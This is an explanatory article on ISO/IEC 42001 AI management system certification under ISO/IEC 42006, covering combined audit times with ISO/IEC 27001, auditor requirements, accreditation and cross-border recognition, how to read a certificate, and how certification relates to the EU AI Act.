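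A security audit can also be much shorter when many people do the same job. ISO/IEC 27006-1 allows a certification body to count only the square root of the number of people who do the same work, if the risk of the work justifies it. In an example from another European Accreditation answer, 49 technicians count as 7.

### A worked example

For the company with 60 people in its ISMS and 20 in its AIMS, a security audit on its own would take about 10 days, assuming that the security table puts 60 people in the same band as 50. It could take slightly longer, because accreditation bodies agreed to treat an earlier version of that table as a continuum, according to European Accreditation's *Audit time for ISO/IEC 27006* (2018). The AI audit would take 4.5, 7 or 9.5 days, depending on the company's role.

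When the audits are combined, MD 11 requires the certification body to work out the audit time for each standard separately, add the results and then adjust the total. The adjustment can increase the total if combining makes the audit more complex, or reduce it by up to 20%.

| Audit days | Only uses a bought model | Only produces the model | Produces and uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
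| AI audit alone | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Both, separately | 14.5 | 17 | 19.5 |
| Largest reduction | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Both, combined | 11.6 | 13.6 | 15.6 |

The company's reduction can be up to 20%, depending on how far it runs the two systems as one and how many of the auditors are qualified for both standards. To measure the auditors' qualifications, the certification body counts the standards each one can audit beyond the first, adds up these counts and divides the sum by the highest possible total. If only one of two auditors is qualified for both standards, the result is 50%. The grid in the June 2023 version of MD 11 then limits the reduction to 10%, even for a fully integrated client. The company that produces and uses its model would then need about 17.5 days instead of 15.6. A company whose level of integration is below 20% gets no reduction.

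IAF replaced that version in September 2023. ISMS-AC's Japanese translation, *ＩＭＳ認証機関認定の実施に係る指針 MＤ11* (2023), shows that the new version kept the 20% limit and the formula for auditors. IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated succeeded it. The new organization appears to have kept MD 11, since *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents*, from the US accreditation body ANAB, lists it among that organization's documents.

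The reduction may not apply to the AI part. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a certification body divide audit time among its auditors but not reduce the calculated total. This rule is probably meant to stop the body from counting one day's work by two auditors as a single day. However, the September version of MD 11 does not apply where a standard specifically prohibits its use, and a strict accreditation body might read the ISO/IEC 42006 rule as such a prohibition. The combined figures in the table are therefore best treated as minimums.

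A company that already has a security certificate may not need a full security audit alongside its first AI audit. According to Schellman, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification takes about two thirds as long. If the company that produces and uses its model adds its first AI audit to a security surveillance visit, the starting point is about 12.8 days, with 3.3 for the surveillance and 9.5 for the AI audit. The largest reduction lowers this to about 10.3 days.

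Some vendors claim that combining the two certifications saves 30 to 40%. For the company that would need 19.5 days for separate audits, that would be about 6 to 8 days, but MD 11 limits the reduction for integration to 3.9. The certification body can cut more time if it also has other grounds. European Accreditation's *Maximum reduction of audit time* (2019) accepted a 30% cut on other grounds followed by a 20% cut for integration, or 44% altogether, but it was addressing the audit-time rules for quality and environmental systems. The vendors may also be counting the client's own work, such as writing one procedure instead of two. MD 11 does not limit those savings, but they do not shorten the audit.

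### How many organizations have both

The ISO Survey for 2024 counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. It did not list ISO/IEC 42001, which was then about a year old, so it gives no figure for AI certificates or for organizations with both. Press releases are a poor substitute for survey data. Sigman recalls an organization that claimed to have the first AI certificate before ISO and IEC had published the final draft of the standard.

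Some of the demand for AI certification comes from large customers. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced an accredited AI certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Both companies also list ISO/IEC 27001 among their certifications. Amazon's AI certificate initially covered four services, far fewer than its security certificate covers. One of the four was Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models.

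## What must certifiers do under ISO/IEC 42006, and what does a certificate show?

An AI certifier must follow ISO/IEC 42006 as well as the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Two SC 27 standards supplement the same general rules, ISO/IEC 27006-1 for security certifiers and ISO/IEC 27706 for privacy certifiers. ISO/IEC 27706 came out in October 2025, on the same day as the redesigned ISO/IEC 27701, and replaced a 2021 technical specification. According to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026), it sets competence requirements for auditors and bases the length of an audit partly on whether the client is a controller or a processor.

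### Independence from the client

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars certification bodies from management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006, as reproduced in NABCB's checklist, bars certifiers from advising their AI clients on artificial intelligence, information security, data protection or risk management. A firm that acts as a company's external data protection officer therefore cannot certify that company's AIMS.

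The certifier can still teach public courses if they contain only generic information, and it can visit a client before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. During the audit, it can point out room for improvement but not recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell the company with the hiring model that it never compares the model's results for applicants of different ages, but not which fairness software to buy.

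Certifiers also must not carry out internal audits for the client, and ISO/IEC 42006 forbids getting around this by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". They must not outsource audits to another firm either, but they can hire individual freelance auditors, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count as outsourcing.

### When a client withholds code or data

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential or sensitive. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the AIMS adequately without that information. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access.

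Suppose the hiring company refuses to show its training data because the files describe past applicants. The auditor could still examine the monthly comparisons of men and women. Checking how the company prepared the data would be harder, so the auditor might ask to see a sample on the company's premises. The rule lets the certifier judge what counts as "adequately", and the certificate does not have to list what the client withheld.

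### Who can audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006 sets these minimums for each auditor:

| Subject | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Education | University level, or equivalent professional training |
| Work | Four years full-time in IT or data protection, and one year related to AI systems |
| Training | 24 hours, including AIMS audits and audit management |
| Audits | Ten audit days or three management system audits in the last five years |

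The wording is unclear about whether the year with AI can count as one of the four years. The earlier audits can be for other standards, including ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, but the auditor must have done them under supervision.

Every auditor needs a working knowledge of AI, though the team can divide up the technical specialities. Together, its members must know all the controls in Annex A and the legal obligations that apply to AI. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. If rejected applicants have complained, for instance, the team should be able to work out whether the cause was a bad test, a test nobody ran or a result nobody acted on.

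A team leader must have taken part in all stages of at least three management system audits. The leader's supervisor must be an experienced AIMS auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such auditors existed when ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, presumably until the end of 2027. A certificate issued just before then could run until late 2030.

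SC 27, by contrast, has dropped quantitative requirements for security auditors' work experience and training. IAF (2024) lists this among the main changes in ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, which certification bodies had until 31 March 2026 to adopt. Fixed numbers are easy for an accreditation body to check, which may be useful in a field where few auditors have a track record, but they are a crude measure of skill. A year of experience "related to AI systems" could mean a year of testing models for bias or, on a generous reading, a year of running the servers that host them.

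Security auditors are useful for AI audits because they already know how to trace a risk from the assessment to a control and its entry in the SoA, and they are used to sampling records. Without them, there would probably be too few AI auditors to meet demand, and a combined audit would be harder to staff.

Auditors may find only the failures they are used to finding. An experienced security auditor would quickly notice that a former employee can still open applicants' files. The same auditor might see twelve signed and dated monthly comparisons and not notice that the company compared average scores, when only the top ten applicants get interviews. The requirements for AI knowledge in ISO/IEC 42006 are meant to prevent this, but during the transition period much depends on how seriously each certifier takes them.

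### Accreditation in 2026

Some accreditation bodies started before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first AI certifier, MHM Advisory, against a draft and then moved it to the published text (Sartoretto, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, 2025). Singapore's programme opened in February 2025 (SAC, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). The certificates that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic announced also predate the final rules, so early accreditation was not quite equivalent to accreditation now.

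In November 2025, the association of European accreditation bodies made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory for accrediting AI certifiers (EA, 2025). The UK body, UKAS, has finished its pilot and assesses applicants against both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Accreditation is also available in India, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, among other places. The joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

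BSI, which is also a certifier, announced on 25 November 2025 that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (press release in ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). It already had accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA, and added accreditation from the American body, ANAB, in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

### Recognition across borders

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The IAF ran this arrangement for certification bodies until its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took it over. Existing recognition continues without interruption, according to a letter from Global ACI that NATA published as *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026).

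It is less clear whether that recognition covers ISO/IEC 42001, because the arrangement has levels. Management system certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1 is one of its main scopes. Below that are sub-scopes, each pairing a standard with the rules for its certifiers, such as ISO/IEC 27001 with ISO/IEC 27006. IAF's *Annex 1*, which gives the position at the end of 2024, lists that pair but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 27701. ANAB's *International Recognition*, a page with news from July 2026, also lists security but not AI, although ANAB accredits AI certifiers.

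The Asia-Pacific association, APAC, does include AI management systems in its regional arrangement. In Europe, EA's *Resolutions of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) record an agreement to consider the privacy rules, ISO/IEC 27706, under the European arrangement. These documents suggest that an AI certifier's accreditation has global recognition at the general level and regional recognition in some places, but probably not yet the specific global recognition that security has. IAS, an American accreditation body, promises "worldwide recognition" for its AI accreditation through the IAF and APAC in its *Management Systems Certification Bodies Accreditation Program Newsletter* (2025), which is more than the IAF's list supports.

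Recognition also takes effect only where a law or a contract refers to the arrangement, according to Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS (2026). Global ACI's model clause for such references specifies accreditation by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". A customer buying AI services should keep that phrase in the contract, since a signatory's recognition for security might not extend to AI.

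No outside body has checked the competence or impartiality of a firm that issues an unaccredited certificate, so customers have to rely mostly on the firm's reputation, though the audit may still have been careful. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns about cheap offers of this kind. Costa's firm competes with them, but the point about missing supervision is right. A customer offered such a certificate could ask for the audit report, the auditors' qualifications and the SoA.

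### How to read a certificate

Suppose the hiring company sends a customer its new AI certificate. The customer might read it like this:

| On the certificate | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | That it is not only the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate |
| Scope | Development and operation of the applicant-ranking model, Leeds | Whether it covers the product and site the customer uses |
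| SoA | Version 1.2 | Which controls that version includes, and why it excludes others |
| Dates | 4 May 2026 to 3 May 2029 | Whether the certificate is still valid |
| Accreditation symbol | UKAS | Whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Labelling | No authority to label products, processes or services | Whether the company's advertising respects this |

The scope is the most important part of the certificate to check. If the company also sells a chatbot that interviews applicants, this certificate does not cover it. The SoA is almost as important because it defines the scope of certification under ISO/IEC 42006, but the certificate gives only its version number. The customer has to ask the company for the document and might get only part of it. The certification body must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, with rare exceptions for reasons such as security.

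Some certificates carry a second mark for the international arrangement. In *The Transition to Global ACI*, ANAB expects the old IAF mark to remain usable until 1 January 2029 or later, so seeing it on a certificate from 2026 is no reason to doubt the certificate.

### Process and outcome

A company can earn an AI certificate honestly even if its model's results are unfair to some people, for example because management accepted a gap between the results for men and women. Auditors also see only a sample of the evidence, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit.

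Defenders can reply that the certificate must include the statement about labelling, and that the client must not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certifier approved one. A company that wants to mark an AI product needs a separate product certification scheme. Such a scheme can use the management system certificate to avoid duplicate testing (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The reply is correct about the certificate, but people who sell and promote certification are sometimes less careful. BSI's press release describes certification as a way to show that clients' AI systems are "developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically". JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* describes a certifier's accreditation as a benchmark for "ethical, transparent, and well-managed AI systems". A customer reading these lines could easily mistake the certificate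 for an assessment of the chatbot or the hiring model itself.

The audit also covers some outcomes as well as processes, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to determine whether the client achieved its AIMS objectives. If the hiring company set itself a maximum gap between men and women, the auditor should check whether it stayed below that maximum. But the company chooses the objective, and a vague one is easier to meet.

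Canada's pilot suggests a way to deal with this. Before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, the Standards Council of Canada tested an audit of an organization's management system alongside reviews of individual AI products and services. According to Sartoretto, the lesson was that the standard is "intentionally general" and that riskier uses need sector schemes with testable criteria, as in food safety. For hiring software, such a scheme could specify which groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap between them.

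Certification does give outsiders somewhere to complain. When a rejected applicant complains to the certifier about a certified company, the certifier must consider whether the company's management system is working. It can audit the company at short notice, and it must suspend the certificate if the system has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements. To complain, the applicant would first have to know that the certificate exists and who issued it.

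ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be much evidence on whether certified organizations cause less harm. The nearest evidence would come from ISO/IEC 27001. Management researchers have studied its effects on share prices and profits, but even a clear gain there would be hard to apply to AI. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and a certificate can win customers without preventing breaches. Counts of security incidents can also mislead, because a company that improves its monitoring may report more of them. Neither profits nor breaches measure what happens to people like the rejected applicants.

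### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters or ranks job applications. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonized European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the Official Journal of the EU has published a reference to that standard. Adoption as a European standard is separate from this publication, so the Slovenian catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the presumption.

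The content of ISO/IEC 42001 also does not closely match the EU AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, including procedures for testing, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents to authorities. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organization's own objectives and gives the organization much more freedom to decide which risks are acceptable.

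The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are therefore writing a different quality management standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17 of the Act. They opened the draft for public comment in October 2025. The following month, the European Commission cited delays to standards when it proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements. The finished standard will create a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal.

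An AI certificate would still save the hiring company some work, since the company would already have records of its data, tests and suppliers. It would then have to assess the ranking model against the Act. For most hiring systems, the Act lets the provider do this internally, so a company could make its legal declaration without an outside assessor, even though an accredited auditor had assessed it for the voluntary certificate.
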